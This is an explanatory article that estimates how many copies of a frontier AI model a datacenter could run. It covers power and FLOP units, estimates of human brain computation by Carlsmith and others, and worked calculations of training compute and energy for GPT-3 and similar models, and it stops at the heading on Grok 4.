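# How much compute and power frontier AI needs, and how far datacenter-scale inference can extend it

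## The question and the units needed to answer it

In artificial intelligence (AI), "compute" means both the arithmetic a system performs and the hardware that performs it. Developers train frontier AI systems, the most capable at a given time, on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, and the largest sites draw as much electricity as a city. Utilities need estimates of this demand to plan their supply. Forecasters need them because a trained AI system is software, and developers can run as many copies of it as the available chips allow.

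Suppose a company fills a datacenter with chips and uses them all to run copies of one trained AI system. How many copies run at once, and how much work do they do? Can the copies together solve problems that a single copy cannot, or only more of the same kind?

### The "country of geniuses in a datacenter"

The best-known answer comes from Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic. In *Machines of Loving Grace* (October 2024), he described a future system he called "powerful AI" and summed it up as "a country of geniuses in a datacenter". He repeated the definition in full in *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026). The system would be smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields. It would work through a computer, as a remote employee does, on tasks that take hours, days or weeks. It would have no body of its own but could direct robots or laboratory equipment.

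Under the rest of Amodei's definition, the hardware used to train the model could then run millions of instances of it, which he says matches the cluster sizes projected for about 2027. Each instance would take in information and act at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed, except when waiting for the physical world or other software. The instances could work on unrelated tasks or collaborate as people do, perhaps with some groups trained for particular jobs.

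Amodei explains the speed in a footnote to the 2024 essay. AI systems of that time could read a page in a couple of seconds and write one in perhaps 20 seconds. Larger models tend to be slower and newer chips faster, and he judged that the two effects had so far roughly cancelled out. Someone who spends a week on a problem types for only a small part of it, so we can't tell from reading and writing speeds how much sooner a fast writer would finish the week's work. He offers no calculation for the number of copies beyond the remark about 2027. Calculating it requires dividing the output of a training cluster by what one copy uses.

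Later versions of the claim are less precise. In the 2026 essay, Amodei asks the reader to imagine "say, 50 million people", each more capable than any Nobel Prize winner. He supposes this number for a thought experiment and doesn't derive it from a count of chips. The same passage describes AI systems as running "hundreds of times faster than humans", then gives the imagined country ten cognitive actions for every human one. These are two of the three different speed advantages in the essay. The business magazine Fortune (2026) retold the idea as a country with the knowledge of 50 million Nobel Prize winners. Amodei still held to the idea in June 2026, when *Policy on the AI Exponential* called such a system likely if scaling laws, the observed tendency of models to improve predictably with more compute, continue for "only a year or two longer". He runs a company that sells these systems,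 and he wrote in 2024 that everything he was predicting could easily prove wrong. The claim is useful mainly because parts of it are specific enough to check.

### Models, tokens and chips

A model is a large collection of numbers together with the rules for combining them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes the usual design, a neural network, as layers of simple processing nodes joined by connections of different strengths. These strengths are called weights, and the weights and the model's other learned numbers are its parameters. Some models use all of their parameters on every piece of text. Mixture-of-experts models use only some parts of the network at any one moment, and the parameters in those parts are called active parameters. The hardware has to hold the whole model in memory but does arithmetic only with the active parameters.

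A model is also only one part of the product people use. In the *International AI Safety Report 2026*'s example, GPT-5 is a model, and ChatGPT is a system that combines several models with a chat window, web access and other software.

Language models handle text in tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks. The *AI Technology Stack Glossary* (2026) from the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission (USCC) gives the example of "unbelievable", which a model may split into three tokens. On average, a token is about three quarters of an English word, so a 750-word answer takes roughly 1,000 tokens. The model produces tokens one at a time, and each requires a pass through the active parameters. Tokens per second is therefore the natural measure of what a set of chips can deliver.

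Training produces the model. It starts with pre-training, the stage that uses the most compute, in which developers show the network billions or trillions of examples and adjust its weights whenever its predictions are wrong. Pre-training takes weeks or months, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. Post-training then refines the model with further examples and with rewards for good outputs.

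Inference means running the finished model with its parameters fixed. A developer pays for a training run once but pays for inference on every token. Amodei's claim depends on the fact that much of the same hardware can do both jobs, so when training ends, a very large cluster becomes free to run the new model.

Inference begins with prefill, in which the chips process the whole input in parallel, followed by decode, in which they generate the output one token at a time. They store intermediate results for the text already processed in the KV cache, so the model can continue without reprocessing it. To make better use of each pass, operators process requests from many users together in a batch. A concurrent instance, or informally a copy, is one running session of the model with its own text and cache. The word "copy" is slightly misleading because thousands of instances may share a single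 stored set of parameters. An agent is an instance that acts over many steps with tools such as a web browser or a programming environment.

The chips are accelerators, built for the arithmetic that AI needs. Most are graphics processing units (GPUs), and Nvidia is their leading designer. Google's equivalent is the tensor processing unit (TPU). An accelerator performs many calculations at once, so it needs a fast supply of data. Manufacturers therefore place high-bandwidth memory (HBM) right beside the processor. HBM holds the parameters and the KV cache and, according to USCC, lets the chip work at full capacity "instead of waiting for data".

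An AI datacenter is a group of buildings full of these chips, with the equipment that powers and cools them. *What you need to know about AI data centers*, from the research organisation Epoch AI, describes a widely used Nvidia cabinet, or rack, that holds 72 GPUs. It stands a little over two metres tall and takes up about half a square metre of floor. Racks in datacenters that do other work commonly draw about 10 kilowatts, but this one draws more than 100. Air cannot remove that much heat from such a small space, so operators run liquid through metal plates fixed to the chips.

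### Power against energy, and a total against a rate

Power is the rate at which equipment uses electricity, in watts. Energy is the amount it uses over a period, in watt-hours. A rack that draws 100 kilowatts uses 100 kilowatt-hours in one hour and 2,400 in a day. Seattle uses around 9 million megawatt-hours a year, and dividing by the 8,760 hours in a year gives an average power of about one gigawatt. Epoch AI uses this average to compare OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, with the city. Writing "one gigawatt a year" is a common mistake that leaves it unclear whether the writer means power or energy.

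Power limits how many chips a site can run at once, while energy determines the electricity cost of a single answer. Some of a site's power goes to cooling and to losses in its electrical equipment. Power usage effectiveness (PUE) measures this overhead as the site's total power divided by the power that reaches the computing equipment. A site that draws 120 megawatts to supply 100 megawatts of computing equipment has a PUE of 1.2.

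Arithmetic needs the same separation. One FLOP, or floating-point operation, is a single addition or multiplication of decimal numbers, and a count of FLOP is a total. FLOP/s is a rate, the number of operations that a machine performs each second. Epoch AI illustrates both with an absurd case. Training Grok 4, a model from the company xAI, took around 500 trillion trillion operations. The AI processor in a 2024 iPad Pro performs about 38 trillion operations per second. So the tablet would need

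5 × 10²⁶ operations ÷ 3.8 × 10¹³ operations per second ≈ 1.3 × 10¹³ seconds,

or about 400,000 years. Epoch AI adds that the tablet's memory would probably rule out the attempt anyway, which is a fair warning about estimates that count arithmetic and nothing else.

The division also assumes that the processor always works at its peak rate, which real chips do not. Utilisation is the share of the peak rate that a job uses, and at 40 percent utilisation the iPad would need about a million years. The peak rate depends on how many bits the chip uses for each number, since arithmetic on shorter numbers is faster. To compare different chips, analysts often convert them into H100-equivalents (H100e), the number of Nvidia H100 accelerators that would have the same peak rate in 8-bit arithmetic.

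A footnote in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists several current uses of the word "compute": the chips together with their software and infrastructure, the chips alone, and a processor's speed in operations per second. Writers on training also use it for the total number of operations. Without a unit, a statement that one system has "ten times the compute" of another could mean any of these.

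### From power to capability

With these units the question becomes a chain of estimates, in which each answer feeds the next.

| Step | Calculation | What the calculation needs |
|---|---|---|
| Power to chips | Site power ÷ PUE ÷ power per accelerator | The draw of each accelerator, with its share of the server and network around it |
| Chips to tokens per second | Accelerators × tokens per second from each | Active parameters, memory, batch size, utilisation |
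| Tokens per second to concurrent instances | Total tokens per second ÷ tokens per second for each instance | The speed of an instance and the length of the text it is working on |
| Instances to human-equivalent work | Instances × the work of each, relative to one person | Time taken on the same task, rate of success, cost of checking |
| Work to capability | No accepted formula | Tests on problems that one instance fails to solve |

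The first three steps combine into one expression:

N = (P ÷ PUE ÷ p) × r ÷ s

Here N is the number of concurrent instances, P is the site's power, p is the power per accelerator, r is the tokens per second each accelerator delivers, and s is the tokens per second each instance uses. The units are consistent, because dividing watts by watts per accelerator gives accelerators, multiplying by tokens per second per accelerator gives tokens per second, and dividing by tokens per second per instance gives the number of instances.

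The copies of a model running on a cluster share its total throughput, so running more copies means running each one more slowly. A cluster that delivers a million tokens per second can run 100,000 instances at 10 tokens per second each, or 10,000 instances at 100. In practice, running instances faster usually lowers the total, because fast instances need small batches, which leave part of each chip's capacity unused. A cluster that could run millions of copies, or run fewer copies at 100 times human speed, may therefore be unable to do both at once.

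Errors multiply along the chain. If four of the factors could each be off by a factor of three, the product could be off by a factor of 81 when all the errors point the same way, and by about nine when they are independent. Such an estimate can distinguish thousands from millions, but not two million from five million.

The fourth step is weaker than the first three because it compares a machine with a person, and the result depends on the task. The fifth is not a conversion, because more tokens may not solve a problem, and only experiments can show whether they do.

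### Three meanings of "more capable"

The claim that more hardware makes an AI deployment more capable can mean three things. The first is that the deployment can run more copies, so that ten thousand instances translate ten thousand documents in the time one instance needs for one. The second is that each copy runs faster, which helps when steps must be done in order or when there is a deadline, such as repairing a server during an attack. The third is that the deployment gets better results, for instance by proving a theorem that one copy would never prove in an ordinary attempt. One route to better results is what researchers call inference scaling, which means using more computation on a problem at run time. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* attributes a growing part of recent progress to inference scaling and post-training.

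Evidence for one of these meanings is not evidence for the others. The number of instances is calculated from chips and tokens, and would be the same even if every instance made the same mistake. When a model scores higher after long reasoning, its result on a given problem is better, but each answer uses more tokens, so the same cluster can complete fewer of them. Running many copies on one problem can also improve the result if a test can easily pick out the correct attempt. How often such a test exists is an empirical question, and the answer varies between fields.

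Amodei's discussion of biology in *Machines of Loving Grace* draws on all three. He argues that many important discoveries do not depend on one another, so researchers could pursue them in parallel, which favours more copies. He also observes that a tiny number of scientists make most of these discoveries, often the same people repeatedly, and takes this as a sign of skill rather than random search. This favours quality, because a million mediocre copies would not supply that skill. Speed helps least in his account, because cells take days to grow and some experiments have to wait for the results of earlier ones. He thinks 50 to 100 years of biological progress could fit into 5 to 10, but is "very skeptical" that 100 years could fit into one.

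He adapts a term from economics and calls the general problem the marginal returns to intelligence, meaning how much more intelligence helps when something else may be in short supply. An air force that has run out of planes gains little from more pilots. The same is true of extra copies of a model, but they can also run short of things inside the datacenter, such as memory, power or a reliable way to tell a right answer from a wrong one.

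## Estimating the energy and computation of a human brain

Amodei's definition compares an AI system with people, and forecasters had been comparing hardware with brains for decades before him. A human brain does all the mental work a person's job requires, so its power use and computing rate roughly indicate what an equally capable machine might need. Physiologists estimate that the brain uses about 20 watts, and most published figures are within a factor of two of that. Nobody has measured its computing rate, and researchers disagree about what to count. Their estimates range from about 10¹² to 10²¹ FLOP/s, a factor of a billion.

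### Where the 20 watts comes from

Physiologists can't attach a power meter to a brain, so they measure its oxygen. The brain gets nearly all of its energy by burning glucose, and its oxygen use shows how much glucose it burns. Researchers draw blood from an artery and from the jugular vein, which drains the head, and compare the two samples:

oxygen use = blood flow × (oxygen content of arterial blood − oxygen content of venous blood)

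The classic figures for the brain's oxygen use come from S. S. Kety, who developed the original methods for measuring blood flow in the brain. *Where Is the Oxygen?* (Schurr, 2025) quotes his average of 3.5 millilitres of oxygen per minute for every 100 grams of brain. A whole brain therefore uses about 50 millilitres a minute, or 20 percent of what the body uses at rest.

Duffy, Caldwell and colleagues (2025), in *Brain glucose extraction is fixed at 10% despite twofold variability*, used the same approach on 75 healthy adults. They measured blood flow with ultrasound and pushed the venous catheter up to the top of the jugular vein, where almost all of the blood comes from the brain and very little from the face or scalp. On average, the brain took 33 percent of the oxygen that reached it. Suppose that a person's brain receives 750 millilitres of blood a minute and that each 100 millilitres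 carries 20 millilitres of oxygen, both ordinary values. The brain then removes about 6.6 millilitres from each 100, or 50 a minute, which agrees with Kety. Burning glucose releases about 21 joules per millilitre of oxygen, so the power is

50 mL per minute × 21 J per mL ÷ 60 seconds per minute ≈ 17.5 W.

*The Natural Science Underlying Big History* puts the brain's energy use at about 400 kilocalories a day, or roughly 20 watts. The lowest figure among these sources is 12 watts, from *The energy challenges of artificial superintelligence*. In the sample that Duffy and colleagues studied, blood flow to the brain was below 500 millilitres a minute in the lowest tenth of people and above 1,000 in the highest tenth. People with less flow extracted more of the oxygen, so energy use varied less than blood flow.

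These measurements are of the brain at rest, but hard thinking may use only a little more energy. Schurr reports an estimate by the neuroscientist Marcus Raichle that doubling the brain's electrical activity would raise its oxygen use by less than 6 percent, though Schurr disputes the measurements behind it.

Only a small part of the brain's 20 watts powers anything like arithmetic. Cells first convert glucose into ATP, the molecule that powers most of their activity, and lose some of the energy as heat. Levy and Calvert (2021), in *Communication consumes 35 times more energy than computation in the human cortex*, break down how the cortex, the brain's folded outer layer, uses its ATP. They count the electrical impulses that neurons send, and the chemicals that neurons release to pass them on, as communication, and the work a neuron does to combine its inputs as computation. The preprint,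 *Cerebral cortical communication overshadows computational energy-use*, puts long-distance communication at 3.5 watts and computation at 0.1 watts.

The split depends on this definition and on many uncertain inputs. Levy and Calvert's earlier version, *Computation in the human cerebral cortex uses less than 0.2 watts* (2020), put computation at 0.2 watts and the ratio at just over 20. The direction of the result seems more certain than the ratio of 35.

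### Carlsmith's four methods

The most thorough attempt to express the brain's abilities in FLOP/s is Joseph Carlsmith's *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020), a report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, since renamed Coefficient Giving. Carlsmith asked how many FLOP/s would be enough to perform any cognitive task that a brain can, given the right software. His examples include writing code to solve a complex software problem within an hour of reading about it, and reviewing a paper submitted to *Nature* within a week. The project grew out of arguments that Amodei suggested while he was a technical adviser to Open Philanthropy. Carlsmith, a philosopher by training, consulted more than 30 experts and tried four methods, which he also summarised in *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes to Match the Human Brain*.

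| Method | Starting point | Result for the whole brain, in FLOP/s |
|---|---|---|
| Counting events | Synapses, firing rates and simple models of a neuron | 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ |
| Scaling up from a region | A program that detects edges and motion, as the retina does | 10¹² to 10¹⁵ |
| Scaling up from a region | Neural networks that predict the retina's output | 10¹⁶ to 10²⁰ |
| Scaling up from a region | Image classifiers, compared with the visual cortex | 10¹³ to 3 × 10¹⁷ |
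| Physical limits | The minimum energy for erasing a bit | At most about 7 × 10²¹ |
| Communication | The bandwidth of one Nvidia V100 GPU | 10¹⁴ or less |
| Communication | The bandwidth of large supercomputers | 10¹⁶ to 3 × 10¹⁷ |

Carlsmith concluded that 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is more likely than not enough to perform tasks as well as the human brain. He put the chance that more than 10²¹ FLOP/s is required at under 10 percent. These are his subjective estimates, and he warned that the experts willing to talk to him may have leaned towards low figures.

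### Counting events at synapses

Carlsmith relies most on counting what neurons do. A neuron signals by firing a brief electrical spike, which travels down a branching fibre to synapses, its junctions with other neurons. At each synapse, the spike pushes the receiving neuron towards or away from firing. In the simplest model, the strength of each push is a single number that the receiving neuron adds to a running total, so one spike at one synapse takes about one FLOP.

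The brain has roughly 10¹¹ neurons and 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses. Carlsmith takes the average neuron to fire between once every ten seconds and once a second, which is slower than many earlier estimates assumed:

10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses × 0.1 to 1 spikes per second = 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ events per second

Carlsmith allows 1 to 100 FLOP for each event, to leave room for complications that the simplest model ignores, which gives 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. A program would also have to work out when each neuron fires. He allows 100 to 1,000,000 FLOP/s per neuron for this, which over 10¹¹ neurons also comes to 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. A million FLOP/s per neuron would be enough to run the Hodgkin-Huxley equations, which describe the currents in a nerve cell in detail, but he expects many computational neuroscientists to consider that much detail unnecessary.

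The brain also learns, by changing the strength of its synapses and growing new ones. Carlsmith assumes that the same range covers learning, partly because many of these changes are slow, but he calls learning a significant source of uncertainty. He expects the brain's other signals, such as chemicals that diffuse between cells, to add little computation because they tend to be slower, less precise or less common than spikes.

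The estimate can change greatly depending on what is counted. A program that updates every synapse at every small time step does far more arithmetic than one that acts only when a spike arrives. Grace (2015), writing for the research group AI Impacts, cites a 2008 estimate by Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom of 10¹⁸ FLOP/s for emulating the brain as a network of spiking neurons. Carlsmith points to a neural network that Beniaguev and colleagues trained to imitate a single neuron in detail. Using such a network for every neuron could require about 10²¹ FLOP/s.

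Other considerations favor a lower estimate. Neurons are noisy, and many seem to carry overlapping information, so a program might reproduce what a group of cells does without simulating each one. The brain also had to be made of cells and fit inside a skull, and evolution could never redesign it from scratch. Carlsmith finds these reasons stronger than those for a higher estimate, though he adds that it is easier to show that a given amount of compute is enough than that it is necessary.

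The worm *Caenorhabditis elegans* gives some reason to doubt estimates of the human brain's computation. It has only 302 neurons, and biologists have had a map of their connections since 1986, but when Carlsmith wrote, nobody had built a simulation that behaved like the living worm across a wide range of conditions. Computing power can hardly be the obstacle with so few neurons. Researchers lacked measurements of what the cells do, and every estimate of FLOP per synaptic event for the human brain has the same gap.

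### Scaling up from the retina and the visual cortex

The roboticist Hans Moravec first estimated the brain's computation by comparing its switching events with those in computer circuits. This gave about 10¹² operations per second, he recalls in *Robot Predictions Evolution*. For his better-known estimate, he avoided most of the biology by using the retina, the layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye, because he thought he could program a computer to do its job.

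Moravec (1998), in *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Chapter 3*, treats the retina as a detector of edges and motion. About a million nerve fibres leave it, each reporting on one patch of the image, and it processes roughly ten images a second. Robot vision programs of the time needed about 100 instructions for one such detection:

1,000,000 detections × 100 instructions × 10 images per second = 10⁹ instructions per second

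Moravec multiplied his estimate for the retina by 100,000, roughly the ratio of the brain's size to the retina's, and got 10¹⁴ instructions per second. As a check, he noted that chess computers had reached world-champion level with about a thirtieth of this power. He thought it plausible that Garry Kasparov, whom IBM's Deep Blue had beaten in 1997, could apply his brain to chess with an efficiency of one thirtieth. This check is weak because nobody had measured Kasparov's efficiency, which could have been almost anything. Better software has also since let ordinary phones play stronger chess than Deep Blue.

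The retina does more than Moravec's program did. It anticipates motion, adapts to changes in light and signals when something expected fails to appear. Carlsmith considered newer neural networks that predict the firing of the retina's output cells, and guessed that a full-sized version would need 10¹³ to 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, at least 10,000 times Moravec's figure for the same tissue. Scaling from the retina to the whole brain adds more uncertainty, because the multiplier ranges from 10³ to 10⁶ depending on whether it is based on mass, volume, neurons, synapses or energy. The retina is also more specialised than the rest of the brain and changes less with experience.

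His other version starts from image classification. EfficientNet-B2, a neural network that sorts photographs into 1,000 categories, needs about 10⁹ FLOP per image. People can recognise about ten images a second, and at that speed the network uses 10¹⁰ FLOP/s. Carlsmith then guesses how much more computation the network would need to match a person, and what share of the brain does comparable work. His middle case assumes 100 times as much computation, or 10¹² FLOP/s, and between 0.01 and 0.1 percent of the brain. Dividing the computation by that share gives 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁶ FLOP/s for the whole brain. He calls these two inputs "very made-up", and his other guesses give results from 10¹³ to 3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. This is weak evidence that 10¹⁷ FLOP/s isn't much too low as an upper figure.

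### Physical limits and communication bandwidth

Physics offers a ceiling that doesn't depend on how neurons work. According to Landauer's principle, erasing one bit of information releases a minimum amount of heat, equal to Boltzmann's constant times the absolute temperature times the natural logarithm of 2. At body temperature, about 310 kelvin, this is

1.38 × 10⁻²³ J/K × 310 K × 0.693 ≈ 3 × 10⁻²¹ J.

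A device that runs on 20 watts can therefore erase at most

20 W ÷ (3 × 10⁻²¹ J) ≈ 7 × 10²¹ bits per second.

Converting erased bits into FLOP requires knowing how many bits each operation erases. If each FLOP erases one bit, an ideal computer could perform up to 7 × 10²¹ FLOP/s on the brain's power. Carlsmith lowers this limit to about 10²¹ FLOP/s for 8-bit arithmetic, and to about 10¹⁹ FLOP/s for circuits that multiply as today's digital circuits do.

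This limits what an ordinary computer could do on 20 watts, but it doesn't strictly limit how many FLOP/s a computer needs to match the brain, because the brain may not work through anything like FLOP. In theory, a machine can carry out complicated calculations while erasing hardly any bits, so the number of bits the brain erases need not track the amount of digital arithmetic needed to do the same work. Several experts were still confident that the true requirement is far below the limit. Carlsmith agrees, mainly because biological hardware uses much more energy than the minimum. Levy and Calvert's audit supports him, finding that neural computation falls short of the ideal number of bits per joule by a factor of 10⁸.

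Carlsmith discusses communication only briefly. Adding processors to a computer helps little if they have to wait for data, so how much information a system can move may indicate how much computation it can use. Paul Christiano, another of Open Philanthropy's advisers, roughly estimated the brain's internal communication capacity and found it no better than that of a V100, an Nvidia GPU that performs up to about 10¹⁴ FLOP/s. This would imply that the brain performs 10¹⁴ FLOP/s or less.

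AI Impacts used traversed edges per second (TEPS), a measure of how fast a computer can follow links through a large random network. Counting each spike through a synapse as one link gives the brain 2 × 10¹³ to 6 × 10¹⁴ TEPS. Eight leading supercomputers had about 500 to 600 FLOP/s per TEPS, and at that ratio the brain would have 10¹⁶ to 3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. The two answers differ by a factor of at least 100, and Carlsmith hadn't vetted either. The supercomputer ratio also reflects engineers' design choices, and there is no particular reason to expect the same ratio in an evolved brain.

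### Operations per joule

Computing efficiency is usually measured in operations per joule, which is the computing rate divided by power. At 10¹⁵ FLOP/s and 20 watts, the brain would perform 5 × 10¹³ operations per joule. Nvidia rates the H100 at about 2 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s in 8-bit arithmetic and 700 watts, and its successor, the B200, at about 4.5 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s and 1,000 watts. The table also includes Frontier, the fastest supercomputer when *The energy challenges of artificial superintelligence* appeared. Its figure is for 64-bit arithmetic, which takes more energy per operation than 8-bit.

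| System | FLOP/s | Power | FLOP per joule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brain, low estimate | 10¹³ | 20 W | 5 × 10¹¹ |
| Brain, central estimate | 10¹⁵ | 20 W | 5 × 10¹³ |
| Brain, high estimate | 10¹⁷ | 20 W | 5 × 10¹⁵ |
| Frontier (64-bit) | 1.7 × 10¹⁸ | 21 MW | 8 × 10¹⁰ |
| H100 (8-bit) | 2 × 10¹⁵ | 700 W | 2.8 × 10¹² |
| B200 (8-bit) | 4.5 × 10¹⁵ | 1,000 W | 4.5 × 10¹² |

Carlsmith's range is too wide to settle whether the brain is more efficient than an H100 or a B200, although people often state as fact that it computes far more efficiently than any machine. On the central estimate, the brain is about 18 times as efficient as an H100 and 11 times as efficient as a B200. On the high estimate, it is about 1,800 times as efficient as an H100. On the low estimate, the H100 is nearly six times as efficient as the brain, and the B200 is nine times as efficient.

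The comparison also depends on what is counted. The chip ratings are peak rates and leave out the rest of the server and the cooling. An H100 at 40 percent utilisation that still drew its full 700 watts would fall short of the central brain figure by a factor of 44. A brain also needs a living body, which uses about five times as much energy at rest as the brain alone, based on Kety's figure of 20 percent for the brain's share.

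It would also be misleading to divide the brain's FLOP/s by only the 0.1 watts that Levy and Calvert assign to computation, but the chip's by its total power. *Dendritic nonlinearities mitigate communication costs* cites figures of about 20 femtojoules (2 × 10⁻¹⁴ joules) for a chip to add two 32-bit numbers and about 1.3 nanojoules to fetch them from memory, some 64,000 times as much. At 20 femtojoules each, a chip could do 5 × 10¹³ additions per joule, which matches the central figure for the brain. So addition circuits alone may already be about as efficient as a brain, and much of a chip's power goes to moving data.

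### What FLOP/s leave out

*The energy challenges of artificial superintelligence* warns that measuring a nervous system's speed in FLOP/s may be "a mismeasurement". A spike is a chemical and electrical event, and counting it as one operation or a hundred is a modelling choice. Carlsmith largely avoids this objection because he does not assume that the brain performs FLOP. He compares the problem to planning a brick bridge when the only existing bridge is made of steel. Studying the steel bridge can help an engineer estimate how many bricks would do the same job, even though no number of bricks is "equivalent" to it and a cleverer design might need fewer.

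His reply works only if neuroscientists can tell what the parts do, and they often can't. Carlsmith himself cites an experiment by Jonas and Kording, who applied standard neuroscience methods to a simulated 6502, a simple microprocessor from the 1970s. They could observe and alter every part of the chip, yet the methods did not meaningfully describe how it processes information. Much of the disagreement among experts is therefore about who has the burden of proof. Some start from simple models that have had some success and ask for evidence that more detail is necessary, while others start from the full complexity of the cell and ask for evidence that a simplification loses nothing important. Stephen Larson, who works on simulating the worm, prefers to plan for the highest estimates until the question is settled.

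Memory raises a more practical difficulty. Carlsmith assumes that a computer has enough memory and bandwidth to keep all its arithmetic units busy, but says that real machines may not. Eugene Izhikevich, who ran an early large simulation of the brain, would have needed 10,000 terabytes to store the strengths of all its synapses. He didn't have that much memory, so his program regenerated the simulated anatomy at every step. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of high-bandwidth memory, so storing 10,000 terabytes would take 125,000 of them. But a single H100 already exceeds 10¹⁵ FLOP/s at peak.

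A more recent simulation ran into the same constraint. *Simulation and assimilation of the digital human brain* (2022) describes networks of 1.5 billion neurons with between 100 and 1,000 synapses per neuron. Storing the extra synapses took more memory, so the number of GPUs rose from 100 to 1,000, and communication between them took more time. Each GPU held about 1.5 billion synapses. At the same density, the 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses of a human brain would need roughly 67,000 to 670,000 GPUs.

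Both examples simulate the brain's anatomy. An AI system doesn't have to copy that anatomy and might store the same skills in far fewer numbers. Still, Levy and Calvert's audit suggests that the brain too uses much more energy to send signals than to combine them, which is another reason not to estimate hardware needs from arithmetic alone. *Dendritic nonlinearities mitigate communication costs* proposes giving artificial neurons active dendrites, modeled on the input branches of a nerve cell, so that they do more processing locally and send less data.

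Carlsmith defends FLOP/s on narrower grounds. A machine with enough memory and bandwidth still has to do the arithmetic, and people planning for advanced AI need a figure before the neuroscience is settled. His colleague Ajeya Cotra needed one for her work on when developers might be able to train such systems. For that purpose, a range with a stated level of confidence is better than nothing, as long as nobody treats 10¹⁵ FLOP/s as a threshold at which machines become as capable as people.

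The history of hardware is a good argument against any such threshold. By 2020, the Japanese supercomputer Fugaku performed about 4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, four times the top of Carlsmith's preferred range, but nobody had software that could do a person's full range of work on it. Moravec had expected computing power to determine how fast AI progressed, and according to Grace he later changed his forecast to a later date, 20 or 30 years from 2009. A differently built system might also need much less computation than a brain, since the brain's design is only one way to do these tasks.

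A budget for running a system also excludes the compute and energy used to produce it. Carlsmith gives the example of ResNet-152, an image classifier that uses about 10¹⁰ FLOP to classify a picture and took about 10¹⁹ to train, a billion times as much. *Catalyzing next-generation Artificial Intelligence through NeuroAI* compares the brain's 20 watts with the more than 1,000 megawatt-hours used to train GPT-3, but watts measure power and megawatt-hours measure energy. A fair comparison would count the energy a brain uses over its years of learning.

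## Estimating what it takes to train a model, from GPT-3 to the present frontier

A brain learns and works on the same 20 watts. A language model's training is a separate job, which ends before the model does any useful work. Two numbers are enough for a first estimate of its size:

C ≈ 6 × N × D

C is the total computation in FLOP, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens in the training text. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020) set out the rule in this form, and most published estimates still use it.

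### Where the six comes from

When a model processes a token, it multiplies each parameter by an input and adds the result to a running sum, which takes 2 FLOP per parameter. Inference needs no other parameter arithmetic. In training, the chips then compare the model's prediction with the actual next token and work backwards through the network to calculate how to change each parameter. This backward pass takes about 4 FLOP per parameter, because each layer requires two calculations: how the error depends on the layer's parameters, and how it depends on the layer's inputs. Earlier layers need the second result to calculate their own changes. Training therefore takes about 6 FLOP per parameter for each token.

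The rule leaves out attention, the operation that relates each token to the earlier ones. In a standard design, attention adds a fraction equal to the context length divided by 12 times the model's width. The width is the length of the list of numbers that represents one token. GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, had a context of 2,048 tokens and a width of 12,288, so attention adds about 1.4 percent. With a context of 147,000 tokens, the same model would use as much compute for attention as for its parameters. Leaving out attention also matters more for small models, as *From Bytes to Ideas* (2025) points out.

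For a mixture-of-experts model, N is the number of active parameters. *UberWeb* (2026) applies the rule to Trinity Large, which has 400 billion parameters but uses only 13 billion for each token. Training it on 17 trillion tokens took 1.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Using all 400 billion parameters in the formula would give a figure 31 times as high.

GPT-3 is simpler because it uses all of its parameters on every token:

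6 × (1.75 × 10¹¹ parameters) × (3 × 10¹¹ tokens) ≈ 3.15 × 10²³ FLOP

OpenAI's own count is 3.14 × 10²³, from a slightly lower parameter count.

Parameter count alone is a poor guide to training compute, which also depends on the number of training tokens. Qwen3-8B, a small open model from Alibaba, has 8 billion parameters but was trained on 36 trillion tokens. Its training took 1.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP, more than five times as much as GPT-3's. GPT-3 was trained on very little text for its size by later standards. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022) estimated that a model of that size, 175 billion parameters, would make the best use of compute if trained on 4 trillion to 12 trillion tokens.

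### From operations to chip-hours and energy

Two more steps turn a FLOP count into energy:

chip-hours = C ÷ (peak FLOP/s × utilisation × 3,600)

energy = chip-hours × average power per chip × PUE

For *Carbon Emissions and Large Neural Network Training*, Patterson, Gonzalez and colleagues (2021) obtained figures for GPT-3's training run from OpenAI. The run used 10,000 Nvidia V100s, each with a peak rate of 125 trillion FLOP/s. The chips averaged 24.6 trillion FLOP/s each, a utilisation of just under 20 percent. Each chip drew 330 watts, including its share of the memory, fans, network and host computer, and the datacenter's PUE was 1.10.

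3.14 × 10²³ ÷ (24.6 × 10¹² × 3,600) ≈ 3.55 million chip-hours

3.55 million hours × 330 W × 1.10 ≈ 1,287 MWh

Spread over 10,000 chips, the work takes 14.8 days. Both results match the published figures exactly because Patterson and colleagues used the same formula, so the match confirms only the arithmetic. The estimate's accuracy depends on OpenAI's measurements of the chips' speed and power, and nobody has published a meter reading for the whole run.

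Estimating training energy from a FLOP count can go badly wrong without measurements. *Carbontracker* (2020) estimated GPT-3's energy this way before OpenAI's measurements were available. It assumed that the chips ran at their peak of 130 trillion FLOP/s and drew their rated 250 watts, and it got 679 gigajoules, or 189 MWh, which is about seven times too low. Assuming full utilisation accounts for a factor of 5.3, and ignoring the rest of the server accounts for most of the remaining error.

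Estimates can be as far off in the other direction. Strubell and colleagues estimated the energy use and emissions of Google's automated search for a better network design. They assumed that Google had tested every candidate at full size, but it had used small stand-in tasks. Patterson and colleagues found the energy estimate 18.7 times too high for an average organisation, and the emissions estimate 88 times too high for Google's own datacenters. Newspapers also reported the figures for the whole search as if they were for training one model.

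Two models of nearly GPT-3's size show how much the hardware matters. *The environmental impact of ICT* (2026) lists 324 MWh for OPT and 433 MWh for BLOOM, both trained on the A100, the V100's successor. BLOOM's figure excludes cooling and other site overhead. Adding these at a PUE of 1.2 brings it to about 520 MWh, still well under half of GPT-3's.

### From GPT-3 to Grok 4

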